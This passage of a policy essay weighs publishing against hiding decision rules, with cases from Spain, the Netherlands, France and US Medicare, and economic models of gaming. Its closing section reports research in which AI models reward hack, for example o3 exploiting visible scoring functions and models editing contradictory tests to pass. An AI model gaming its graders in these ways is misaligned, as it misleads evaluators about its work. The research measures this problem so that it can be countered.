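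The reports may encourage improvement more than gaming. A pupil who reads that an economics course gave mathematics marks a lot of weight can work harder at mathematics, but cannot easily fake the marks. Teachers could inflate the marks, which would be harder to detect. The court case was about access to the criteria and produced no evidence about improvement or gaming.

Parliamentary evaluators viewed the new balance favourably in July 2020, according to a further answer published by the Assemblée nationale. However, the deputy who counted the lottery courses complained that applicants still could not assess their chances of admission. The reports improve accountability for last year's decisions, but school-leavers choosing where to apply need to know how this year's decisions will be made.

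### Electricity discounts in Spain

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, and a program called BOSCO checks who qualifies. A household applies to its supplier, which enters the household's details on a ministry website. BOSCO then returns one of three results to the supplier: the household meets the requirements, it does not, or the check could not be carried out.

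The government made everyone who received the discount register again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by FSFE, a charity that campaigns for free software, reports that close to 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme. An estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. The rules had become stricter and some eligible people may not have applied, so these figures do not show that BOSCO was at fault. But rejected applicants began contacting Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. BOSCO had automatically turned down one of them, a retired widow who, according to FSFE, qualified for the discount whatever her income.

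Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted the request for everything except the source code. That year Civio revealed that errors in BOSCO kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio went to court for the code to find out whether it contained more errors.

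Two courts refused to order the release of the code. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, quotes the second refusal at length. In that 2024 ruling, the National Court held that copyright alone justified withholding the code. It also relied on a report by the head of the technical unit that runs BOSCO. According to the report, an attacker could find an unknown flaw in the code and use it to read or alter records of people's income, disabilities or experience of gender violence. The attacker might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

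The report gave the court some evidence for the security claim, though it came from an official with an interest in the outcome. Both sides could question it at a hearing, and the National Court pointed out that Civio could have submitted its own evidence.

The National Court also cited a limit on disclosure that protects the state's "surveillance, inspection and control". An authority worried about gaming might well use this limit, but the judges described harm from hackers, not from applicants who changed their answers or circumstances to suit the rule.

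The risk of gaming would have been a weak argument for secrecy anyway, because a decree and a ministerial order from 2017 already set out who qualifies. Someone who wanted to cheat could learn something new from the code only where it departed from those published rules, and Civio wanted to find such departures. At the final hearing in July 2025, Civio said that if it could not have all the code, it would accept the part that decides who qualifies, so that it could check that part against the law.

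On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the source code. Spanish law requires any limit on access to be justified and proportionate in the particular case, so the ministry could not refuse just by naming a protected interest. By FSFE's account, the judges found that the code contained no applicants' personal data and that the possible harm to intellectual property mattered less than checking a program that vulnerable people depended on. They acknowledged that publication could increase some security risks, but said it would also encourage officials to design the software more carefully and might let independent experts find flaws the ministry had missed.

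The lower courts had accepted that secrecy made BOSCO safer, while the Supreme Court also considered how openness might make it safer. If a Spanish agency refused disclosure to prevent gaming, the courts would presumably weigh that risk against the benefits of publication, including the possibility of better decisions. No Spanish judge had to weigh gaming in the BOSCO case, because the ministry was defending the secrecy of the program, not of the conditions for getting the discount.

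Civio's page on the case reports that the ruling gives Civio access to the complete code, but the page lists no findings from that code. The ruling has not ended resistance elsewhere. In August, Vink (2026) wrote in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing further requests, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services. Civio planned to record agencies' arguments for refusing and to choose two or three cases to take to court. If one of those algorithms uses criteria that no law or decree sets out, the agency will have a better reason to argue that disclosure would enable gaming than the ministry had with BOSCO.

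### Fraud investigations in the Netherlands

The Dutch government did cite the risk of gaming when it defended SyRI, a system that combined files from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The District Court of The Hague (2020) describes how it worked. Local and national agencies proposed a project, and a government processor replaced people's names with codes and compared their data with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, and more points for rarer ones. Anyone who scored above a cutoff was a potential hit, and analysts at the labour inspectorate then decided whom to report for possible investigation.

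The law allowed SyRI to use 17 broad categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. People whose files SyRI searched did not know which indicators it used or how many points each was worth. The government could keep a risk report on someone for two years and did not have to tell them it had filed one.

The social affairs ministry decided in 2017 to keep the risk models secret, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*. The following year the political party D66 drafted a motion asking the government to publish the algorithms or, failing that, to hold a technical audit. The responsible minister, Tamara van Ark, advised against the motion, warning that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour if they saw the models. Her warning was an argument against publication, but not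 against a confidential audit by independent experts.

AlgorithmWatch adds that many of the factors were already known or easy to guess. The government had given parliament examples, such as a benefit recipient whose bank balance had grown very quickly, or one who had rented several garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. Another sign was unusually low water use, which might mean that nobody lived at the address but could also be due to a frugal household or a broken meter.

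Knowing the signs would have helped some offenders more than others. A couple who falsely claimed to live apart could have left a tap running in the empty flat to make it look occupied, but they would have found it harder to remove a contradiction between tax and benefit records held by different agencies. They could have made the records agree by telling both agencies the truth or the same lie, so an observed change in behaviour would not necessarily have been gaming.

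Several civil rights groups, joined by the trade union federation FNV, took the state to court. The state told the judges that SyRI used a "simple decision tree" to compare existing facts, but it would not show them the model or its indicators, arguing that citizens "could then adjust their conduct accordingly". Showing the model to the judges alone would not have helped anyone cheat, but evidence in a civil case normally goes to the other side too, which here included campaigners who wanted to publish it.

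The court considered what the secrecy prevented it from checking, including the state's own description of the system. It did not ask the state to prove that people would adapt, or decide whether that fear was exaggerated. The judges could not tell whether the warning signs were valid, or whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. This possible link was a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

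The judges agreed that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it. But the law had to give people adequate protection from arbitrary intrusion into their private lives. Because the court could not see the risk model, and no other safeguards made up for that, it could not conclude that the intrusion was always necessary and proportionate. It ruled on 5 February 2020 that the provisions on SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect.

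Under this approach, secrecy weakened the state's case even though nobody had disproved its claim about gaming. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that such claims should be open to rebuttal, because a decision-maker may be protecting its own interests. The Dutch judges could rule against the state without suspecting its motives, because the law offered too little in place of openness, such as an independent review before each project.

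The court refused the claimants' request to order disclosure of the SyRI model, because another legal procedure was available for that and because SyRI's illegality did not oblige the state to reveal how it worked. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Rotterdam and some other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. SyRI ended without the model being released, so the case provides no evidence of what people would have done with it.

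### Household checks in France

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, may provide that evidence, because it has published a scoring formula that it still uses. French law partly supports the government's earlier warning about gaming, because it lets agencies withhold documents whose release would hinder the detection or prevention of offences. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Secrecy was part of the dispute, but they also objected to discrimination and the use of personal data.

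After Cnaf published the new version of its formula, the risk of gaming was a poor reason to keep defending the secrecy of the older one in court. A claimant who wants to avoid a check this year needs the current formula, which is online. The old weights might help that claimant if Cnaf planned to use them again, but they would be more useful to someone trying to show that the earlier score had discriminated against them.

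Knowing the published formula also does little to help a claimant game it. A household that receives the top-up for low-paid workers could reduce its risk score by claiming less, but it would give up money every month to avoid a check that might never happen. A claimant without a guardian cannot easily get one to look less risky.

Cheats who know about the penalty for lowering the state's income figures by more than €150 a month could exploit it. Someone who had planned to hide €300 a month could hide €149 and avoid the penalty. The agency would lose a warning sign, but the claimant would hide only about half as much income.

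Many of the households Cnaf wants to find have no reason to game the score because they do not know anything is wrong. For instance, a parent who has forgotten to declare a child's earnings will not study the formula to keep inspectors away.

Cnaf could use its random checks to measure the effect of publication, by seeing whether overpayments had become more common among households with low scores. If so, the score would be getting worse at finding overpayments, possibly because people had learned how to keep their scores low. The agency would have to allow for the new system of automatic income declarations, which changes the kinds of mistakes people make. It would also have to wait to see the full effect, because until January 2028 the 24-month score will still include months from before publication.

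A fall in overpayments would also need careful interpretation. The score might flag fewer problems because publication had helped prevent them by encouraging claimants to declare their income more accurately.

### Treatment requests in the United States

In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help review doctors' requests for certain treatments. On 25 March the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, sued the agency that runs Medicare for records about the trial (EFF, 2026). EFF lawyer Kit Walsh warned that using an algorithm to make such decisions could lead to "unwarranted—and even discriminatory—delays or denials of necessary medical care".

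Access to these records is especially important because Medicare pays the companies according to how much unnecessary spending they prevent, so they can gain by refusing too many requests. A patient who receives one refusal cannot tell whether the software refuses similar patients too often. Records of how the agency tested the software, how many requests it refused and how often appeals succeeded would help answer that question without revealing how the software scored each request.

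The companies have a more plausible claim to trade secrecy than the Spanish ministry did, because they compete to sell their software. But that claim applies to what a rival could copy, so it gives the agency little reason to withhold rates of refusal or successful appeals.

Any gaming would mostly be by doctors, who write the requests. A doctor who knew which phrases the software looked for could add them to a patient's file, much as some German doctors reported dialysis that had never happened. But doctors also need to know the medical criteria for approval, and Medicare already publishes many of its coverage rules. The agency would have a stronger case for withholding the software's warning signs than for withholding those criteria.

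American law recognises gaming as a ground for secrecy in some cases. The Freedom of Information Act, under which EFF sued, lets agencies withhold law enforcement guidelines if their release could reasonably be expected to risk helping people get round the law. To use this exemption, Medicare would first have to persuade a court that records about reviewing treatments count as law enforcement records. After that, the standard of proof can be low. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a law firm's request for the tax authority's guidelines on settling cases about a type of tax shelter. It held that the agency only had to explain logically how releasing the guidelines might create a risk of tax evasion, without proving that anyone would use them that way.

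## Ways to disclose part of a rule

Courts in these cases usually have to decide whether an authority must hand over a particular document. An authority has more options if it considers disclosure while designing its rule. It can publish the rule without saying whom it will check, or publish the criteria without their weights. It can show the whole rule to an auditor, or to everyone once the decisions are final. It can also design the rule so that a cheat gains little by knowing it.

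### Random checks

An authority can publish all its requirements and keep only its inspectors' locations secret. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines when an authority should announce its checks instead, using the example of police trying to stop speeding.

Suppose a road is 10 miles long, the police can patrol 2 miles of it, and the fine is 100 for each patrolled mile on which a driver speeds. If the police keep the location secret, a driver has a one in five chance of meeting a patrol on any mile, so each mile of speeding costs 20 in expected fines. A driver who values speeding at 15 a mile obeys the limit all the way. A driver who values it at 30 a mile speeds all the way. If the police announce which 2 miles they will patrol, both drivers slow down there and speed on the other 8.

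| Value of speeding, per mile | Miles without speeding, patrols secret | Miles without speeding, patrols announced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 2 |

If both kinds of driver use the road, secrecy prevents more speeding when more than a fifth of drivers are of the first kind.

The same reasoning applies to school tests. If an exam will cover 2 of 10 topics and the school doesn't say which, students who learn easily will study all 10. Students who find studying hard may give up, and would learn more if the school named the 2 topics. Lazear therefore recommends telling these students exactly what the exam will cover, although they will learn nothing else.

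The police can also announce part of their plan. If they say that both patrols will be somewhere in the first 6 miles, the chance of meeting one there rises to one in three per mile and the expected fine to about 33 a mile. Even the driver who values speeding at 30 now obeys the limit for 6 miles, which is better than either full secrecy or full disclosure achieved. Spreading the patrols over 7 miles would cut the expected fine to under 29 a mile, so that driver would speed everywhere again. Police can also concentrate checks in time. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

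An authority that picks people to check by a random draw can publish its whole procedure in advance, because the result of the draw does not exist yet. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that tax evaders then face a risk of detection that they can reduce but never eliminate. But a purely random draw wastes many audits on honest taxpayers, so tax authorities also look for warning signs, which they keep secret. American tax law does not require the Internal Revenue Service to disclose its standards for selecting returns if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

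Random checks deter people only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the low chance of a check. Suppose a false answer about a stove is worth 1,200 a year to a family and the welfare office visits one household in 20. A family that thinks only about money will lie unless the penalty, on top of losing the benefit, is more than 22,800, which no poor family could pay. The office can still use random visits to measure how common false answers are, but it cannot rely on them to prevent lying.

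### Hidden weights

A decision-maker can also tell people what it will measure but not how much each measure will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar for civil service exams in 1830, because he thought candidates who could not predict which part of a subject would come up would have to prepare all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes him and describes how some law schools responded when the magazine *U.S. News* published the weights in its ranking, which included 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' success in finding work. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates.

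Ederer and colleagues model a job with two tasks, one of which the worker finds slightly easier. The employer wants both done but does not know which task the worker finds easier. Pay rises in proportion to measured results on each task, with a separate weight for each. If the employer publishes the weights, it cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a menu of contracts. Ederer and colleagues instead have the employer choose at random between two sets of weights, one favouring each task, and keep the choice secret until the work is done.

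A simplified example shows how this spreads effort. A hospital manager has 10 hours to divide between shortening waiting times and preventing infections. Preventing infections is more trouble, and it would take an extra 0.2 an hour to make up for that. If the health service pays 2 for each hour's results on either task, the manager spends all 10 hours on waiting times. Suppose instead that the service tosses a coin to decide which task will earn 3 an hour and which will earn 1. Ten hours on waiting times will then earn either 30 or 10, while an even split will earn 20 for certain. A manager who dislikes risk therefore has a reason to do some of both.

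If the manager's dislike of risk is worth *r*/2 times the variance of the reward, the best difference between the hours spent on the two tasks is

*g* = *k* / (2*rd*²),

up to the 10 hours available. Here *k* is the extra trouble of the less pleasant task, and *d* is how far each weight is from the average. With *k* = 0.2, *d* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the difference is one hour, so the manager spends 5.5 hours on waiting times and 4.5 on infections. With *r* = 0.01, the manager hardly minds the gamble and ignores infections as before. More unequal weights, such as 4 and 0, would double *d* and divide the difference by four.

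The employer pays for this balance because people want higher pay for taking a risk. Some of the risk comes from the coin, and some from luck in the measured results. Equal weights let good luck on one task offset bad luck on the other, whereas unequal weights make the reward depend mostly on one of them. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than hidden weights in any of these cases:

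- The employer already knows which task the worker prefers.
- The worker is not averse enough to risk to do both tasks.
- The employer does not value balance highly enough.

They also prove that hidden weights can beat every transparent contract of the same simple type, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task over another, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on the measurements. In these cases the employer does almost as well as if it knew the worker's preference. The comparison leaves out more complicated pay schemes, which might do better but would be hard to design and explain.

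Hiding the weights in a rule leads people to spread their effort across all the criteria, which is useful when the effort itself is useful. A hospital that prevents infections in case they count helps its patients. But a family that doesn't know which possessions count against it may lie about all of them, since four false answers are as easy to write as one. AI developers can similarly randomly drop some of the criteria they use to grade a model, and the benefit again depends on how the model responds. The decision-maker also has to draw new weights regularly, because people will learn any that stay the same.

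### Rules that make faking pointless

A sharp cutoff gives people just below it a strong reason to fake their scores. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, study rules that remove this reason by letting the chance of success rise gradually with the score. Let *α*(*s*) be the chance of winning with score *s*, and let *c*(*t*|*s*) be the cost of faking score *t* when the true score is *s*, as a share of the prize's value. No one gains by faking if

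*α*(*t*) − *α*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*|*s*)

for every pair of scores. In words, the extra chance of winning is never worth more than the cost of getting it.

In the earlier example, applicants' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those who scored 5 or above before any faking would repay. A loan was worth 2 to an applicant, and each faked point cost 1. Applicants therefore gain nothing by faking if their chance of a loan rises by at most 50 percentage points for each point of score. The lender could refuse everyone up to 4, accept everyone from 6, and give those in between a chance that rises steadily from zero to certainty. An applicant at 4.5 would have a 25% chance. Faking a score of 5.5 would raise it to 75%, a gain worth 1, but would also cost 1.

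| Published rule | Wrong decisions | Average loss per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 5 | 20% | 0 |
| Cutoff at 7 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Chance rising from 4 to 6 | 5% | 0.1 |

Under the cutoff of 7, the loss is the effort qualified applicants put into raising their scores. Under the gradual rule nobody makes that effort, but some qualified applicants between 5 and 6 don't get a loan. Even so, no applicant is worse off than under the cutoff of 7, and many are better off. The lender is worse off, because the gradual rule leads it to make errors on 5% of applicants.

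Perez-Richet and Skreta call the lender's loss the price of honesty. They find that it can be very small while the benefit to applicants is large, at least when a big lie costs proportionately less than a small one, as with software that cheats an emissions test. For costs of this kind, they identify four things that favour a rule under which nobody fakes:

- The designer cares about the applicants' welfare.
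- The designer cares about wider harm from faking, such as a loss of public trust.
- Faking is expensive.
- The score is a poor guide to who deserves the prize, so little is lost by relying on it less.

Either of the first two concerns can be enough without the other if it is strong enough.

The designer has to know roughly what faking costs, which may differ between applicants. If a forger will raise anyone's score for 0.1 a point, the lender's rule can raise an applicant's chance of a loan by only 5 percentage points for each point of score, so the best applicant's chance can be at most 50 percentage points higher than the worst one's. A question that people can answer falsely at no cost, such as one about cooking fuel on an unchecked form, cannot affect the result under such a rule. Inspections add an expected penalty for lying, which lets the office give truthful answers more weight.

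A gradual rule also treats people with the same score differently. A lender may find it awkward to explain to a refused applicant with a score of 5 why another applicant with the same score got the loan, and the refused applicant will want proof that the draw was fair.

### Checking the claims that matter

School districts often cannot use a gradual rule, because a child either has a brother at the school or does not. They can check such claims without hiding how they choose which ones to check. Bansal and colleagues' method for deferred acceptance checks any claim once it could affect who gets a seat.

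Suppose a school has two seats and its lottery ranks three applicants in the order student 1, student 2, student 3. Student 1 claims to live nearby. Student 3 claims to have a sibling at the school, which counts for more. Student 2 claims nothing. Student 1 will get a seat whether or not either claim is true, because at most one other student can rank higher. Student 3 will get a seat only if the sibling is real, so the district needs to check only student 3's claim.

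In general, the school looks for a claim that would be decisive under some combination of true and false claims by the other applicants. If it finds one, it checks that claim and looks again, because the result may have made several other checks unnecessary. A claim that did not matter in one round may need checking in a later round if new applicants arrive. When the claims are true, checking the strongest ones first minimizes the number of checks this method needs at each decision, and that number never exceeds the number of seats at the school.

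In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, waiting to check a claim until the student applied to the school concerned cut the average number of checks from 4,214 to 1,577. Also leaving out claims that could not matter cut it to 1,000. Making 30% of the claims false raised the average only to about 1,140.

They also tested the shortcut of checking only students who end up with a place. One at a time, they falsified 12,500 claims that had mattered at some stage but not to the claimant's own final place. The shortcut would have missed all of these lies, but only 37 changed the final result, each affecting about four students on average. A district short of staff might accept that risk, although affected families would have good reason to complain.

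Under this method, publishing the selection rule does not help a liar, unlike publishing the warning signs in a tax return. But a student with no real priority loses nothing by inventing one, because if the claim fails, the student is treated as if the form had been honest. Only students with a genuine priority risk something by exaggerating, since in the model they lose that priority too if they are caught. A district that wants fewer false claims therefore still needs a penalty. The model also assumes that every check is accurate, which is optimistic for addresses that families rent for a few months.

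### Showing the rule only to auditors

Some rules rely on features that people can change cheaply and officials cannot easily check. The decision-maker may then want to limit who sees the rule. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert argues that regulators should prefer audit disclosure to operational disclosure when three conditions hold together:

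- The people facing the rule have strong incentives to optimise against it.
- They have the technical capacity to work out how their inputs affect decisions.
- There is a gap between what the rule measures and what it is meant to achieve.

Talbert's examples are credit scores and internet search rankings. In both cases, an industry grew up to improve scores or rankings without making borrowers more reliable or web pages more informative.

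These examples support secrecy less than they seem to, because the industries exist even though American scoring companies and search engines keep their formulas secret. People who meet the second condition may be able to work out much of a rule themselves. Secrecy then mainly keeps the rule from people who can't work it out, and they may include the people with an error to correct. It can still slow the experts down, which may be enough if the decision-maker changes its rule often.

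Talbert accepts that secrecy makes decisions harder to challenge. People should at least learn that an algorithm was involved and the general categories of information it used, and they should have a way to contest the result. Knowing the general categories would not help a family spot a wrongly recorded gas stove. The office could show the family the recorded facts without the weights, which would tell a liar only what was already on the form.

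A rule can also be shown to people other than the public and the regulator. Researchers can study confidential data in the US Census Bureau's secure research centres without taking it away, and Talbert suggests similar access to algorithms. Cofone and Strandburg add that a judge can examine a formula in private, or show it to the other side's lawyers and experts under an order not to pass it on. Such an order might have let the Dutch court see SyRI's risk model without making it public.

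### Using error rates to decide who sees what

Talbert's conditions are about the people being judged, while Cofone and Strandburg start with the rule's mistakes. Their test requires a decision-maker to publish how often it wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly accepts them, both for the whole population and for important groups. The overall rate can mislead, because a formula that is wrong about 10% of people might be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another.

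| Mistakes | Is gaming a good reason for secrecy? | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Few of either kind | Rarely | Usually the full rule, with some protection for trade secrets |
| Many of both kinds | No | Nearly everything |
| A moderate number, evenly spread | Sometimes | Features people cannot game to the public, the rest to an overseer if needed |
| A moderate number, unevenly spread | Only if the decision-maker can justify the imbalance | Enough for the public or an overseer to judge the justification |

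One argument for publishing very accurate rules is that they are usually hard to game. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Five years of volunteering for ten hours a week is strong evidence of devotion, and few people would do it just to get the job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but it is also poor evidence because people volunteer briefly for many reasons. Some accurate rules are still easy to game. Being seen at a gang's secret meeting place may identify its members almost perfectly, but once they learn that the police are watching, they can meet somewhere else.

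That exception may be wider than Cofone and Strandburg suggest. A computer searching thousands of features can find some that predict well only because nobody has had a reason to change them, such as the number of books in a child's home. A rule that is accurate while secret may therefore become less accurate once it is published. A decision-maker would also need to estimate how easily people could change each feature, as the researchers in Kenya did with phone use.

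At the other extreme, Cofone and Strandburg would publish a very inaccurate rule because there is little accuracy to protect. Someone who changes their answers may be correcting one of the rule's many wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a crude rule may be justified where a better one would cost too much, for example as a first cut before a careful review, but the decision-maker has to argue for that.

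When a rule is moderately accurate, its pattern of mistakes can help to test a benefits office's claim that it withholds the rule to prevent gaming. The claim is hard to believe from an office that wrongly pays many households and does little about it, and more believable from one that rarely pays anyone by mistake. But an office that rarely pays by mistake may also be turning away many poor families, who could use disclosure to show that they qualify. The office might prefer not to help them, because each successful applicant adds to its costs.

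The two tests can give opposite answers about a bad rule. Talbert treats a large gap between the measure and the goal as a reason to hide the criteria from the people being judged, whereas Cofone and Strandburg treat it as a reason to publish them. The disagreement depends partly on what would happen after publication. If publication would shame the office into finding a better measure, temporary gaming may be acceptable. If the office has no better measure, because most people work for cash and nobody records their earnings, publication could make the little information it has useless. An office that makes this argument should have to show what other measures it tried.

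Counting wrong decisions also requires knowing what the correct decisions would have been. The office can investigate a random sample thoroughly, as Cnaf does, or follow up past decisions. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can estimate its wrongful refusals only roughly. Cofone and Strandburg would accept approximate error rates as a starting point. They propose releasing information in phases, beginning with the error rates, the sources of the data and the outcome the rule predicts, followed by more detail if these reveal a problem.

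### Publishing the rule afterwards

Some decision-makers publish a rule only after their decisions are final, as French universities do with their detailed admissions criteria. This protects the next round from gaming only if they change the rule before then. Exam boards can release last year's paper because they write new questions each year, but a welfare office cannot easily change its definition of poverty that often.

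An agency could keep the general criteria and draw new weights, or publish a fraud model once its replacement is running. People may still be able to infer a good deal about the new model from the old one. Delay also harms the people affected, since a family that learns in December why it got no benefit in January has gone without it in the meantime.

Some systems revise their rules after every decision, so, as Kroll and colleagues observe, any published version is already out of date. That makes it less useful for gaming, but also less useful for explaining a particular result. An applicant needs to see the version that the office used to decide their case, and needs some reason to believe that the office has not altered it since.

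### Sealing a rule in advance

A cryptographic commitment gives the applicant that reason. It works like a sealed envelope that the office hands over before it sees any applications. The steps might be these:

1. The office writes its complete rule in a file, adds a long random key, and puts both through a public mathematical function that produces a short string of characters.
2. It publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the rule, and the office cannot feasibly find a different rule that gives the same string.
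3. It receives the applications and decides them.
4. It shows the rule and the key to an auditor, who recomputes the string and reruns the decisions.

If the strings match, the rule is the one the office chose at the beginning. The key prevents outsiders from testing a guess at the weights by putting it through the function and comparing the result with the published string.

Kroll and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office could give a refused family a proof that the sealed rule, applied to the family's own answers, produces a refusal. The family could check the proof without learning how much a gas stove counts. They would know that the office had not made up a special rule for them, but they would not know whether the rule was sensible.

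Lotteries need extra care, because any result of a random draw looks legitimate. Even if a result had only a 1 in 100 chance, nobody can prove from that result alone that the draw was dishonest. A corrupt official with a computer can rerun a draw thousands of times in a few minutes and keep the result that suits a friend. To prevent this, the office can commit to a secret number before applications open. After they close, it adds a number from a public draw, such as balls from a machine, and uses the total to generate the lottery. The official could not have known the public number when choosing the secret one, and cannot change the secret one afterwards. Whoever runs the public draw must not know the secret number, or they could rig the total.

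Kroll and colleagues propose tools of this kind for the American lottery for immigration visas. A school district could use them to prove that it had not altered its lottery numbers, which families otherwise have to take on trust.

A commitment does not improve the rule it seals. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools cannot guarantee that a rule is unbiased, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. If employers have long paid one group less, a formula that relies on past earnings can disadvantage that group even though it applies the same steps to every applicant. The facts fed into a sealed rule may also be wrong. The office could prove that it had followed its rule even if it had wrongly recorded that a household has a gas stove.

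A sealed rule could even be aimed at one person. Kroll and colleagues warn that postcode, sex and month of birth may be enough to identify someone. The office can also prove that its rule ignores such details, but only if someone thinks to ask for proof. People may still learn the rule from its results, as the swindler with 30 SIM cards did.

### When auditors are weak or captured

Audit disclosure works only if the auditor finds problems and acts on them, and even a diligent auditor may miss many. An auditor who can only run test cases and see the results cannot try every possible input, and may not be able to tell why two similar people got different answers. Reading the code helps, but Kroll and colleagues describe contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. Backdoors in some commercial security products went unnoticed for years despite expert review.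 Kroll and colleagues recommend designing software from the start so that others can prove things about it, since no general method can establish how every program will behave.

Auditors can also be unwilling to look closely. A firm that depends on the company it audits for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a regulator may be short of staff or employ people who hope for jobs in the industry. Talbert considers the argument that the public must see the criteria because regulators may fail to act, but replies that publication would shift enforcement to people who are not accountable for the results. Talbert argues that stronger oversight is a better remedy, including independent auditors with the power to inspect private models, a duty on companies to report significant differences between groups, and legal routes for individuals to challenge decisions.

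But a government that has let its regulator become weak may not be willing to strengthen it. Until it does, people subject to a secret rule have neither public disclosure nor an effective auditor. Talbert's reply is more convincing where an effective auditor already exists. School audits have varied in effectiveness even within one country. Chicago's inspector general found thousands of faulty admissions, while an external auditor in Boston missed the errors in letters about exam schools.

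Cofone and Strandburg regard public disclosure as the gold standard and warn that any intermediary could create the same problems it is meant to solve. They would choose the auditor according to who makes the decisions. An expert government agency is better suited to overseeing companies than to overseeing other parts of government. Independent auditors can examine either, provided someone checks who pays them. A union or campaign group could inspect a rule on behalf of the people the rule affects, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to them. All of these may need experts in both data science and the subject of the decisions, and few people know both.

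The public can also check the auditor's work to some extent. Published error rates would show that a formula was refusing many poor families even if the official report called it satisfactory. A commitment also stops the office from showing one rule to a friendly auditor and another to a court. If a second auditor later opens the same sealed rule and finds a fault, the office cannot claim the fault was added after the first inspection, and the first auditor will have to explain why they missed it.

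## Telling AI models how they will be graded

Companies that build AI models and organisations that test them also use decision rules. Here the decision subject is a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the model's output. During training, the company uses the scores to adjust the model. In an evaluation, people use the scores to judge how capable the model is and how far to trust it. A model that gets a high score without doing the intended task is gaming its grader. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

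A model can learn about its grader in several ways. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts a great many tasks, and the company adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can learn what the grader tends to reward without anyone stating it, much as borrowers can work out a lender's threshold from its decisions. The prompt, the written instruction for a particular task, may also include the criteria for success. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may find the tests for its work in its working folder.

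Experiments on models avoid some of the problems of field studies in schools and welfare offices, because researchers can give the same model the same task hundreds of times and change only what they tell it. However, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a non-profit that tests new models, points out that a model receives no reward for a high score in such a test. If it cheats, it probably does so because cheating earned high scores on similar tasks in training. An evaluator therefore cannot discourage gaming by offering a smaller reward, as a lender might by making smaller loans.

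### Showing a model its tests

METR tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two collections of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could read the entire scoring function, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

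METR suggests that seeing the scoring function made it easier to exploit and may also have prompted the model to try. But it adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder than those in HCAST, and that the two use different scaffolding, the software through which a model acts. METR also examined every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where it had found cheating among the highest scores. On HCAST it reviewed only the runs that another model had flagged, so it may have missed more cases there.

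In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) kept the tasks the same and changed only what the model could see. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain whole numbers. The right answer for the range from 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The prompt tells the model to put the instructions ahead of the tests, so any model that passes has broken the instructions, and an honest model should score 0%.

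In one set of tasks, the researchers took real faults in large software projects and changed a single expected answer in each. GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, passed 76% of these tasks. It passed 54% of a second set, in which they added a test that contradicted an existing one, and only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one changed answer.

On the software projects, Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access to the tests. When models could read and edit the tests, they cheated often. When the tests were hidden, cheating almost never succeeded, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks and prevented some of the cheating. This worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, and less well for models that had cheated in other ways.

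The result for hidden tests is weak evidence about honesty, because a model that cannot see that the altered test requires 3 could hardly pass it, even if it would otherwise cheat. The lower honest scores also show a drawback of secrecy, since programmers use tests to find their own mistakes.

The exact rates are also in doubt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of the 348 tasks in the first set and 66 of the 348 in the second, because the alteration had broken the test file. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model given a contradictory test can repair the test and openly report the change. ImpossibleBench counts this as cheating because the prompt forbids it, but a user might welcome the repair.

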